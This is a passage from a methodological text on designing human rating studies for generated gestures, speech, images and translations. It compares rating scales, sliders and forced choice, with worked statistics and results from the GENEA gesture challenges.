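Putting both questions on one page is convenient and common. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), raters saw four images side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 for image quality, match to the prompt and cultural representation. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) showed raters a prompt with two responses and told them to score relevance and fluency "separately and independently". That instruction may help a little, but telling raters to ignore motion quality did not work in a 2020 gesture contest.

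Giving raters both scales can prevent dumping, where they use the only available scale to express a judgement it wasn't meant to measure. But their answer to one question may then influence their answer to the other (the halo effect), which is a reason to ask the two questions separately.

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared the two arrangements for text. Three systems each turned a hundred lists of facts into sentences, and three crowd workers rated every output for naturalness, informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the list) and overall quality. In one arrangement, raters saw the list and answered all three questions together. In the other, each question was a separate task, and the naturalness task left out the list. Raters either used a six-point scale or scored outputs in proportion to a reference sentence, so that an output twice as good as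 the reference got twice its score. In RankME, the method the paper introduces, they also scored the systems' outputs relative to one another.

| Correlation between | Six-point scale, together | Six-point scale, separate | RankME, together | RankME, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
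| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The paper concludes that asking for each criterion separately minimises the correlations between them. The design doesn't quite support that, because it separated the tasks and hid the input at the same time. Naturalness and quality became less correlated, but raters could no longer see the input when they judged naturalness. They could see it when judging both informativeness and quality, and the correlation between those two went up. Hiding the input may well account for most of the drop for naturalness and quality. Naturalness and informativeness, the pair closest to human-likeness and appropriateness, had little correlation to remove even when raters scored them together.

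Separate tasks more clearly improved agreement between raters. With RankME, agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness and from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which describes a larger contest between 20 text-generation systems, also collected the two ratings separately and showed raters the input only for quality.

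Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, isolated the effect of layout better, although they studied offensive tweets. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling task covering the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
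| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two batches, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two batches, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Each label was most frequent when people applied it to a whole batch before starting on the other label. Dumping could explain this, since someone who finds a tweet offensive but is asked only about hate speech may say yes. Tiredness in the second batch could also explain it. The single screen gave the lowest rates for both labels, perhaps because people who can tick several boxes often stop at one. Layout affects the answers, but the experiment can't show which layout gives the most accurate ones.

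Telephone engineers face a similar problem when they test software that removes background noise from calls. The software often damages the voice as well, and listeners who have to give one score don't know how much weight to give the noise and the voice. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) set out a standard method, P.835, in 2003 and approved a revised version on 29 July 2026. It has listeners attend to each quality in turn. According to the summary of ITU's *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems* (2026), this makes listeners less uncertain and their ratings more reliable than a single scale does.

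Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, describe an online test in which listeners hear each clip three times. After one hearing they rate the voice from "very distorted" to "not distorted", after another the background noise from "very intrusive" to "not noticeable", and after the third the overall quality from "bad" to "excellent". The order of the voice and background ratings is random, but the overall rating always comes last so that it can't influence the others. Playing the clip only once saved a lot of time but significantly changed the results. With three hearings, the test costs about twice as much as one with a single scale.

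Listeners seem able to rate a voice separately from the background noise. In a 2021 contest, the winning system raised the average background rating from 2.61 to 4.66, while the voice rating only went from 3.89 to 3.90. If the cleaner background had strongly influenced how listeners rated the voice, the voice rating should have risen too, unless the system had also damaged the voice enough to cancel the effect. But it is much easier to separate a voice from traffic noise than to judge a gesture's timing separately from its smoothness.

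Playing the clip separately for each scale may matter less when the aim is only to rank systems. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea put seven scales in one task and let the clip loop while people answered. Across the systems in a 2023 contest, the average scores for voice, background and overall quality correlated with those from a P.835 test at 0.95 to 0.97, and the order of the teams hardly changed. Averages over many ratings can agree even if individual listeners don't keep the scales separate.

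Human-likeness and appropriateness should probably be rated in separate tests. A human-likeness test that leaves out the input needs only a human-likeness scale, because raters can't report a mismatch they can't perceive. An appropriateness test also needs somewhere for raters to record complaints about stiff movement or a robotic voice, unless both options in a choice share the same movement. The evaluator can add a human-likeness scale for these complaints and still take the actual human-likeness scores from the test without the input. Ideally, different people should do the two tests. If the same people do both, the human-likeness test should come first, because otherwise they may remember the input while rating human-likeness.

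### Too many scales

If one extra scale helps, several more might seem better still. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, show how that can go wrong. They asked 124 crowd workers to read conversations about films and rate each on 18 qualities, including accuracy, trust, rapport and humanness. Many of the ratings collapsed into one general impression. For example, satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy formed a single tight cluster. (*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, asked to grade three criteria at once, sometimes gave them identical grades, so the researchers used a separate prompt for each.)

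Humanness was one of the few qualities whose ratings were distinct from the general impression, but it was also the least reliable. After allowing for raters' severity, a single rating had a reliability of 0.12, against 0.30 for accuracy. Averaging about five raters raised these to 0.41 and 0.69. The low figure for humanness may be due more to the material than to the raters, because both people in every conversation were human and there can't have been much difference to detect. Müller and colleagues recommend a small core of scales, but they had no comparison group with fewer scales, so the halo might have appeared even with three.

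Extra scales don't help if raters can't tell what they refer to. In the seven-scale speech test, agreement even among expert listeners was only about 0.26 for reverberation and for tone colour.

Another danger is smearing, which Reyes, Castura and Hayes (2016) describe as the opposite of dumping. In *Characterizing dynamic sensory properties of nonnutritive sweeteners with temporal check-all-that-apply (TCATA)*, about 120 people in each of two experiments tasted sweeteners and ticked whichever of six words applied, such as "metallic", "licorice" and "drying". When a sweetener had an unfamiliar side-taste, some people ticked all six. A rater who feels that something is wrong with a character's hands, but can't say what, might likewise mark it down for smoothness, realism, variety and timing at once.

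### A sample instruction sheet

These instructions are for gesture clips that raters score one at a time. The answer labels repeat the wording of the question instead of running from "Bad" to "Excellent". The human-likeness test comes first and has no sound:

> You will watch short, silent videos of an animated character who is talking.
>
> **How much does the character move like a real person?**
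>
> Answer from "Not at all like a real person" to "Just like a real person".
>
> Judge the movement and ignore the character's face, body and clothes. Real people can be clumsy, fidget or stand still, so the movement doesn't have to be graceful or interesting. You don't need to guess what the character is saying or which program made the video. You can give several videos the same score. If anything else bothers you, tell us in the comment box.

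The appropriateness test has sound and a second scale for complaints about the movement itself:

> You will watch short videos of an animated character talking. Please keep the sound on. **How well do the character's movements fit the speech?** Answer from "Don't fit at all" to "Fit completely". Movements can fit the rhythm of the speech, its meaning or the speaker's mood, and don't have to fit all three. Stiff movements can still fit the speech, and lifelike movements can fail to fit it. **How much does the character move like a real person?** Use this scale, not the first, to mark down movement that looks stiff, jerky or physically impossible. Your two scores can be similar or very different.

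For other kinds of output, the evaluator can keep the same structure and change the questions:

| Output | Human-likeness, without the input | Appropriateness, with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic image | How much does this look like a photograph of a real scene? | How well does this picture show what the prompt describes? |
| Speech in a conversation | How much does this sound like a real person talking? | How well does this way of speaking suit the conversation so far? |
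| Translation | How much does this read like something a person wrote? | How fully and accurately does this give the meaning of the source? |
| Chat reply | How much does this read like something a person wrote? | How well does this reply respond to the message? |

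## Choosing between category ratings, sliders and forced choice

After wording the question, the evaluator has to decide how raters will answer it. Raters can give each output a label such as "Good", place several outputs on sliders side by side, or choose between two. The format affects how much raters' personal habits distort the results, how many systems a test can include, and whether the scores can be compared with those from another study.

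### What the rater does

In absolute category rating, which the ITU's recommendation P.800 describes for telephone speech, raters judge one stimulus at a time. In a speech test like those in *TTSDS2* (2025), a listener plays a clip and picks a number from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk showed each picture for three seconds and then a screen of five labels. Raters can compare the stimulus only with their memory of earlier ones and their own idea of "good".

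Parallel sliders come from an audio test called MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor). The listener hears several versions of one recording, presented together on a page, and scores each from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of the original, and another is a deliberately degraded version called the anchor.

Jonell, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *HEMVIP*, adapted the method to video. A rater sees a row of play buttons with a slider under each, and a coloured border marks the slider for the video that is playing. Jonell and colleagues left out the compulsory anchor because there is no standard way to make a gesture bad, whereas cutting the bandwidth degrades audio. They also left out the explicit reference, so raters don't have to give any video 100. This may make the method better suited to rating human-likeness. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) proposes that listeners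 in slider tests reward speech for matching the human reference, which is unfair to a synthetic voice that reads the sentence differently but just as naturally.

In a forced choice, the rater sees or hears two stimuli and picks the one with more of the named quality. Many tests also allow other answers. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) let raters answer "left", "right" or "equal". Nagy and colleagues let raters choose a weak or strong preference in either direction, or a tie.

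Allowing ties helps distinguish disagreement between listeners from a lack of preference. Suppose 100 listeners compare two voices, and 45 prefer the first, 45 prefer the second and 10 have no preference. For another pair of voices, the numbers are 5, 5 and 90. A strict forced choice would probably give about 50% for both pairs, though listeners disagree about the first pair and can't tell much difference in the second. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) therefore reports two numbers, the share of listeners who express any preference (90% and 10% in this example) and the direction of the preference (zero in both). But raters must decide how small a difference counts as none, and some will say "equal" much more readily than others, which reintroduces the response bias that a forced choice was supposed to remove.

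### From answers to numbers

The mean opinion score is the average of $N$ ratings:

$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Researchers disagree about whether category labels can be averaged. The labels have an order, but the step from "Fair" to "Good" may not be as large as the step from "Good" to "Excellent", and the spacing may differ between languages.

Averaging category ratings as if the categories were evenly spaced can change which system wins. Suppose ten people rate two voices. Voice A gets four ratings of "Fair" (3) and six of "Excellent" (5), for an average of 4.2. Voice B gets ten ratings of "Good" (4), for an average of 4.0. If listeners actually regard "Excellent" as only half a step above "Good", it should count as 4.5. The same ratings then give A an average of 3.9, and B wins.

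Many researchers average category ratings anyway, and this often works well enough with five or more categories and plenty of ratings. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) recommends testing differences with a rank test, which uses only the order of the ratings, because the usual confidence intervals for mean opinion scores may be too narrow. Those intervals rely on a normal approximation that fits the scores badly.

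Choices need a model to turn them into scores. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927. Each stimulus produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the rater picks whichever impression is stronger. In the simplest version, the impressions of A and B are independent and normally distributed, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between them then has mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, so

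$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a normal curve below a given point and $d'$ is the same measure of sensitivity as before. If A is a human clip and B a generated one, this is also the proportion of correct answers.

The two raters described earlier both had a $d'$ of 1.03, although one called 60% of generated clips human and the other only 10%. Each was right 65% of the time when judging clips singly (counting human and generated clips equally), but should pick the human clip about 77% of the time when given pairs. The raters hear equally well in both tasks, but they are more accurate with pairs because each answer draws on two impressions instead of one and doesn't depend on a personal cut-off.

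The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength $s$ and makes the probability that A wins equal to $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Elo ratings are the same model with $s = 10^{R/400}$, which gives the form that Nagy and colleagues use:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 200-point lead gives A odds of $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.16 to 1, so A wins about 76% of the time. In Thurstone's model, a $d'$ of 1 gives the same percentage. The two models also make similar predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400 and should win 91% of the time. In Thurstone's model, two steps of 1 add up to a $d'$ of 2, which gives 92%.

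Both models place every system on one line, but raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which doesn't fit on a line. Mantiuk and colleagues say such cycles are quite common when people compare every pair, especially if the images are similar. Cycles can arise when several qualities matter, for instance if one gesture clip has the best rhythm, another suits the words best and a third best fits the speaker's mood. A separate problem occurs when every rater prefers A to B, because the data then put no upper limit on A's lead.

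### Range and context effects

People tend to use the whole scale whatever they are rating, a bias studied by the psychologist E. C. Poulton. Conner, Land and Booth demonstrated it with a lime drink in *Effects of stimulus range on judgments of sweetness intensity*. They found they could avoid it by giving the scale a meaningful midpoint, "ideal" sweetness, and choosing drinks whose average rating fell near it. A question about timing could similarly put "on time" between "too early" and "too late". Human-likeness has no such midpoint, because a character can't move too much like a real person.

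The mix of stimuli matters as well as their range. In Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between two tendencies:

$$C = wR + (1-w)F$$

$R$ is the stimulus's position between the weakest and strongest stimuli in the test. $F$ is its rank among everything the rater encounters, and is included because people try to use each category equally often. The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1.

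Schifferstein and Frijters (1992), in *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity*, gave 24 people sugar solutions of five strengths. For half of them, each batch of 25 cups contained 11 of the weakest solution, then 7, 4, 2 and 1 of the stronger ones. For the others, the numbers ran the opposite way. Take the middle solution, and suppose that its sweetness seems halfway between the extremes, so $R = 0.5$. In the mostly weak batch it sits about 80% of the way up the ranking, and in the mostly strong batch about 20%. If $w$ is also 0.5, then $C$ is 0.65 in one batch and 0.35 in the other. On a seven-point scale that is 4.9 against 3.1 for the same drink. (The weight and the spacing are assumptions made for the arithmetic.)

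The tasters rated each solution sweeter when most of the others were weak. The effect was about as large on a 150-millimetre line as on a seven-point scale, although earlier work had found smaller effects with more categories. It also persisted even though everyone had tasted water and a very sweet solution as references for the two ends. Sliders and anchors therefore don't solve the problem. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, describe a similar result for MUSHRA, where scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples even though the anchors stayed the same.

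Their own experiment measured how much scores for synthetic speech can change when listeners rate a narrower set of sources. They started from an earlier test of 187 sources, mostly synthesisers and voice converters but with some natural recordings, and ran new tests on roughly the top half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth. The smallest test had 11 sources, five of them natural speech. In the original test, no sample from those 11 had received the lowest rating. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave the lowest rating many times, and the worst source's score fell by 1.28 points on the 5-point scale.

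Listeners still took some account of absolute quality, since they gave high ratings more often than low ones. The narrow test was also more sensitive, finding 25 statistically significant differences among the same 11 sources, compared with 2 in the original test, with only slightly more ratings for each source. The original test had included much worse systems, which reduced the differences between the ratings of good ones.

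Cooper and Yamagishi's last example is the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2, which had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022. The studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from being rated alongside better systems. This makes mean opinion scores hard to compare across studies. A new system that scores 4.1 in its own paper may be worse than one that scored 3.6 against stronger systems.

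Forced choice avoids some of these distortions because raters have no scale to stretch, but it doesn't make results from different studies comparable. A 70% win rate depends on the opponent. An Elo rating of 1,100 has no meaning outside its benchmark, because adding 100 points to every rating there changes none of the predictions. *Assessing image quality*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, describes the scale from pairwise comparisons as transferable between experiments. This is fair for the scale's unit if raters are similarly consistent, but aligning two such scales still requires at least one system or recording that appears in both.

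Range effects may also make conflation worse. Suppose six gesture systems differ greatly in human-likeness but fit the speech about equally well. Raters who feel they should use the whole appropriateness scale may score one clip at 80 and another at 30 based on how human the movement looks, because that is the most visible difference between the clips.

### Agreement, time and information

A strict choice between two stimuli carries at most 1 bit of information. A five-point rating carries up to 2.3 bits, and a slider with 101 positions up to 6.7. But a rater who would set the slider to 62 today and 74 tomorrow provides fewer than 6.7 bits, so the formats have to be compared on real data.

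Mantiuk and colleagues compared four formats, using ten photographs compressed or sharpened to different degrees. The formats were category ratings of single images, category ratings of an image together with its original, forced choice, and a continuous scale on which raters marked how much better one image was than another. Forced choice separated similar images best, significantly better than either kind of category rating. To have an 80% chance of detecting a typical small difference, a researcher would need 66 single-image ratings or 29 forced choices. Asking how much better an image was took longer and didn't improve the results.

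Forced choice was also fast. The table shows how many photographs most observers could get through in 30 minutes, judging every version of each.

| Versions of each photograph | Category rating, single image | Category rating, with original | Forced choice | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 40 | 170 | 130 |
| 4 | 43 | 24 | 97 | 65 |
| 8 | 26 | 13 | 44 | 27 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 31 | 18 |

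The forced-choice figures depend on a sorting algorithm that used earlier answers to choose the next pair. Comparing every pair of $n$ versions takes $n(n-1)/2$ choices, or 28 for eight versions. Mantiuk and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of images, and that category ratings may do better when the differences are larger.

Forced choice saves less time with videos, because people can't take in two clips at a glance. Wolfert and colleagues asked 100 people which of two gesturing characters moved in a more human-like way, and also had them rate the same kinds of clips from 1 to 5. People took about 25 seconds to choose between two clips and 31 seconds to rate both. Part of that gap may come from the interface, which let people play both videos at once only when they were choosing. The reliability of an average over 12 people was 0.77 for choices and 0.62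 for ratings. The two formats produced somewhat similar rankings of the clips, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

The evidence for appropriateness is thinner. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked only eight people to judge how well captions described images. These participants were faster and agreed more when they chose the better match than when they rated matches directly.

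Sliders can save time when a test includes many systems. Jonell and colleagues put eight versions of a gesture clip on each page, and raters took an average of 176 seconds per page. At 32 seconds per pair, comparing all 28 pairs would have taken 896 seconds. This slightly overstates the advantage of sliders, since eight scores contain only seven independent differences, whereas 28 choices are 28 separate answers. Still, statistical tests on the average slider scores agreed with an earlier pairwise test about which differences were significant in 27 of 28 cases, across one question about human-likeness and three about how the movements related to the speech. Many raters complained about hearing the same speech eight times, so using fewer sliders per page might be easier on them.

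An evaluator can also skip some pairs. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a test of this on groups of 50 paintings, with 1,225 possible pairs per group. Elo scores from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with scores from all 1,225. An AI model made the judgements in place of people, who may be less consistent. Webb and Picinali's *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) uses simulations to compare ways of choosing the most informative pairs. Bayesian sampling gave the most robust scores among the established methods, and their own new procedure found the right ranking fastest.

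With thousands of outputs, category ratings are often the only practical option. For *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) needed a score for each of 14,000 images that AI models had enlarged from small originals. Comparing every possible pair would have required about 98 million comparisons. After a pilot with 50 images, they chose five-point ratings and collected at least 13 for each image. Raters saw neither the small original nor a high-resolution reference, so an attractive image could score well even if the model had invented its details. Kukuzei and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure how good the images look, and they treat faithfulness to the original as a separate question.

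Forced choice is most useful when systems are close to human quality, because two systems can have different flaws and still both deserve a 4 out of 5. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the organisers of this contest, for systems that change a singer's voice or style, added forced choices to their five-point ratings for this reason. They ran separate preference tests for naturalness and singing style, and left out other qualities because they lacked the resources for more comparisons.

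A forced choice shows only which system is better, not by how much. As Wolfert and colleagues point out, the better system may still be poor. Including recordings of real people among the options helps with human-likeness, because the evaluator can then report how far each system is from those recordings.

### How the translation workshops changed formats

Machine translation researchers have tried most of these options at a yearly workshop where research groups enter their systems in a contest. In the mid-2000s, the most common method of human evaluation used two five-point scales. For adequacy, raters judged whether the system's output conveyed all, most, much, little or none of the meaning of a reference translation. For fluency, the labels for translations into English ran from "Flawless English" through "Non-native English" to "Incomprehensible".

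Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) tested the rating scales in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, collecting over 81,000 judgements from more than 100 people. Raters saw up to five translations of a sentence, along with the source and a human reference. Depending on the screen, they scored adequacy and fluency, ranked the translations from best to worst with ties allowed, or ranked only the translations of a highlighted phrase.

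The researchers measured agreement with the kappa coefficient, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is how often two raters gave the same answer, and $P(E)$ is how often they would do so by guessing. Guessing gives 20% agreement on a five-point scale and 33% on a pair of ranked translations, because the first translation can be better, worse or equal.

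| Task | Same answer | Kappa, different raters | Kappa, same rater twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency scale | 40% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy scale | 38% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Ranking sentences | 58% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Ranking phrases | 69% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Some raters had used the scales to rank translations. When Callison-Burch and colleagues kept only the order of the scores, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, still below the figure for direct ranking. Adequacy and fluency scores were also highly correlated, so the researchers suggested that the distinction between them "might be false". They recommended replacing both scales with ranking.

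The case for ranking was good, but it didn't show that adequacy and fluency are the same thing. The raters had no guidance on how many grammatical errors separated one level of fluency from the next, or on how to measure meaning. They scored both qualities in one task with the reference in view, so each score could influence the other. Ranking took 20 seconds per sentence and the scales took 26, but the scales produced two scores, so ranking wasn't clearly quicker. People can also agree more about an overall judgement simply because it is a different question.

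Denkowski and Lavie, in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, offer a more ordinary explanation for the correlation. Raters can't get much meaning from a badly garbled sentence, so it scores low on adequacy too. At the other end, a translation that conveys everything has to be nearly fluent, because small changes in word order or endings can alter the meaning. (Whether the scores still move together once such real links are allowed for is a matter for later analysis.)

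The workshop made ranking its standard method in 2008 and 2009. Agreement fell from 0.37 to 0.32 in 2009, which Denkowski and Lavie attribute to the growing number of similar systems. They also describe cases that raters couldn't rank consistently. Suppose three translations are identical except for one word, which the first mistranslates, the second omits and the third leaves in the original language. These faults are easier to describe on separate scales, because the omission may leave a fluent sentence that has lost some meaning, while the foreign word makes the sentence less fluent. A ranking forces raters to decide which fault matters more, and doesn't record how they decided.

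In 2016 the organisers tried separate assessments of adequacy and fluency again, this time with sliders from 0 to 100, alongside the ranking.

### What a forced choice fixes

A forced choice removes differences in how generously people use a scale, but not differences in what they value. If the question is "Which is better?", those values determine the result.

Suppose clip A scores one point higher than clip B in human-likeness and one point lower in appropriateness. A rater who gives human-likeness 70% of the weight and appropriateness 30% prefers A by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and a rater with the opposite weights prefers B by 0.4 points. If the two kinds of rater are equally common, each clip wins half the time. This looks like a tie between similar clips, even though all the raters may agree that A looks more human and B is more appropriate.

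A forced-choice question has to name one quality, as in "Which character moves more like a real person?" This is enough to measure human-likeness if the input is hidden from raters. For appropriateness, both options should also be equally human-like. The surest way to make them equal is to use a mismatched pair, which shows the same output once with its own input and once with the input for a different output.

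| Format | For human-likeness, without the input | For appropriateness, with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Category ratings | Best for thousands of outputs, or when the question is how good each one is by itself. Scores are comparable only within the test. | Useful when mismatches are easy to see, such as an object missing from a picture. Add a human-likeness scale for other complaints. |
| Parallel sliders | Best for about four to eight systems with outputs for the same input. Include recordings of real people if possible. | Quick for a first comparison, but risky when the systems differ in human-likeness, because the rater sees those differences side by side. |
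| Forced choice between systems | Best for a few systems of similar quality, especially near human level. Allow ties if it matters whether people see any difference. | Suitable only if the outputs are about equally human-like. |
| Forced choice between matched and mismatched inputs | Not applicable. | Best when the evaluator can swap inputs, because the output is the same on both sides. |

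## Measuring fit with mismatched pairs

Gesture researchers developed the mismatched pair through the GENEA Challenge, a contest for systems that generate gestures from speech. (GENEA stands for Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents.) Entrants train their systems on the same recordings. The organisers put everyone's motion on the same animated character and recruit the raters. They held the contest in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and changed how they measured appropriateness each time.

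### Real gestures with the wrong speech

Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues (2021) report on the 2020 contest in *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data*. Five teams' systems and two older ones generated upper-body gestures for 40 recordings of one actor's speech, each about ten seconds long. The organisers ran two studies, each with 125 people using parallel sliders. In one, people watched silent clips and rated how human-like the motion looked. In the other, people also heard the speech and answered "How appropriate are the gestures for the speech?" The organisers told them to disregard the quality of the motion.

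The organisers also showed the actor's real movements, both with the original speech and shuffled, so that the speech was paired with movements he had made while saying something else. Shuffling keeps the movements just as human but removes their connection with the words.

| Source of motion | Human-likeness (median) | Appropriateness (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, with his own speech | 72 | 81 |
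| Actor, shuffled | 72 (same movements) | 56 |
| System SC | 57 | 50 |
| System SD | 60 | 49 |
| System SE | 49 | 47 |
| Older system using only the words | 55 | 38 |
| System SA | 38 | 35 |

The shuffled gestures scored higher for appropriateness than any system's gestures, although every system used the sound of the speech, its words or both. A median of 56 is in the band labelled "Fair".

People may have rewarded lifelike movement despite the instructions. They had no other scale for it, so some of this could be dumping. The actor's gestures may also have suited his other sentences fairly well, since many gestures are simple beats that go with almost any speech. In an earlier study with different recordings, a system had beaten shuffled motion. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that those recordings may have contained more pauses, which make a mismatch easier to spot because the character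 gestures while saying nothing.

The scores for human-likeness and appropriateness did not always agree. The older word-based system scored higher than SE for human-likeness but nine points lower for appropriateness. The organisers concluded that they had only partly separated the two qualities.

*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, the report on the 2022 contest, later re-analysed the 2020 data and found a correlation of 0.51 between the average human-likeness and average appropriateness of individual clips. Human-likeness could therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in appropriateness ($0.51^2 = 0.26$), even though the scores came from separate studies.

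Qualities other than realism may also affect judgements of fit. In their 2024 proposal for a leaderboard, Nagy and colleagues describe an experiment by Saund and Marsella in which people read a transcript, watched silent clips of real gestures, and rated how well the gestures matched the meaning and how energetic the speaker looked. People showed no significant preference for the right gestures over randomly chosen ones, and they tended to rate gestures as a better match when the speaker looked energetic.

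### Comparing each system with itself

The 2020 report recommended comparing matched and mismatched motion from every system, and the organisers did this in 2022. They tested 11 systems on 48 clips with 822 people. For appropriateness, each rater saw two clips from the same system with the same speech. One clip showed motion generated for that speech, and the other showed motion generated for a different recording. Raters chose the clip whose motion matched the speech better, or said the two were equal.

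If a system ignores the speech, raters have no consistent reason to prefer the matched clip, and it should score about 50% however lifelike it is. The score counts each tie as half a vote for the matched clip:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{matched} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all responses}}$$

For a system with the code name FSH, raters preferred the matched clip 445 times and the mismatched one 262 times, and called them equal 166 times. That gives

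$$\frac{445 + 166/2}{873} = 60.5\%$$

FSA, another system, shows why the change mattered. Its median human-likeness in the silent test was 71, against 70 for motion capture, but raters preferred its matched clips only 57.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for motion capture. Under the 2020 method, FSA would probably have received a respectable appropriateness score too, because its motion was lifelike.

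The correlation between human-likeness and appropriateness also fell. The 2022 contest had separate divisions for full-body and upper-body motion, for which *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* reports correlations of 0.26 and 0.32. Human-likeness could now account for 7% to 10% of the variation in appropriateness.

The correlation remained because the two clips still showed different movements. Even a good system produces some clips that look better than others, and raters may pick the better-looking one. Each movement appears once as the match and once as the mismatch, so these differences should roughly cancel in a system's average. They still add noise, which pulls scores towards 50%. In Thurstone's model, a score of 74% corresponds to a $d'$ of 0.91. If differences in realism between clips add a variance of 1 to each comparison, the same $d'$ produces a score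 of only $\Phi(0.91/\sqrt{3})$, or 70%.

### From percentages to sensitivity

Converting the scores to $d'$ shows how well raters could tell matched motion from mismatched motion.

| Source of motion | Preference for matched clip | $d'$ | Share of the motion-capture $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 74.0% | 0.91 | 100% |
| FSH | 60.5% | 0.38 | 41% |
| FSA | 57.1% | 0.25 | 28% |

These figures assume that raters who answered "equal" would have split evenly if they had been forced to choose. A more careful model assumes that people answer "equal" whenever the difference between their two impressions is smaller than some threshold $c$. Then

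$$P(\text{matched}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'-c}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{mismatched}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d'-c}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For FSH these proportions are 0.510 and 0.300, and solving the two equations gives $c = 0.35$ and $d' = 0.39$. Under this model, about 52% of the tied responses would have gone to the matched clip, so splitting them evenly introduces little error. Leaving the ties out introduces more error, because it raises the score to 62.9% and $d'$ to 0.47.

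Splitting "equal" answers evenly works less well if raters choose "equal" because they are tired or not listening. They might have noticed a difference if they had paid attention, so the score would be too low.

### Fit to a conversation partner

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes the next contest, which had 12 entries and two baseline systems. The three possible answers in 2022 had left wide margins of error, so the organisers now let raters say that one clip was "clearly" or "slightly" better, or that the two were equal. They scored the answers from −2 (the mismatched clip is clearly better) to 2 (the matched clip is clearly better) and averaged them.

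On a scale from −2 to 2, motion capture averaged 0.81 and the best system 0.39, while most systems averaged between about 0.10 and 0.27. Two entries did no better than chance. The best system's average is 60% of the way along the scale, but raters preferred its matched clips 62% of the time after splitting ties. These percentages differ because the average also reflects how strong the preferences were, so only the 62% is comparable with scores from 2022.

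The 2023 contest also tested whether a character reacted appropriately to the person it was talking to. The organisers chose 29 moments when the partner was speaking and the recorded listener had visibly reacted, for instance by nodding. They made a second version of each conversation that kept the main character's speech but replaced the partner with one from another conversation. Each system generated motion for both versions.

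Raters then saw both motions with the original partner. The character's speech and the partner's behaviour were the same in the two clips, and only the character's movements differed. Raters chose the clip in which those movements suited the conversation better.

| Source of motion | Fit to own speech | Fit to partner |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| SG | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| SA | 0.11 | 0.09 |
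| Baseline given the partner's behaviour | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Baseline not given the partner's behaviour | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| SH | 0.09 | −0.21 |

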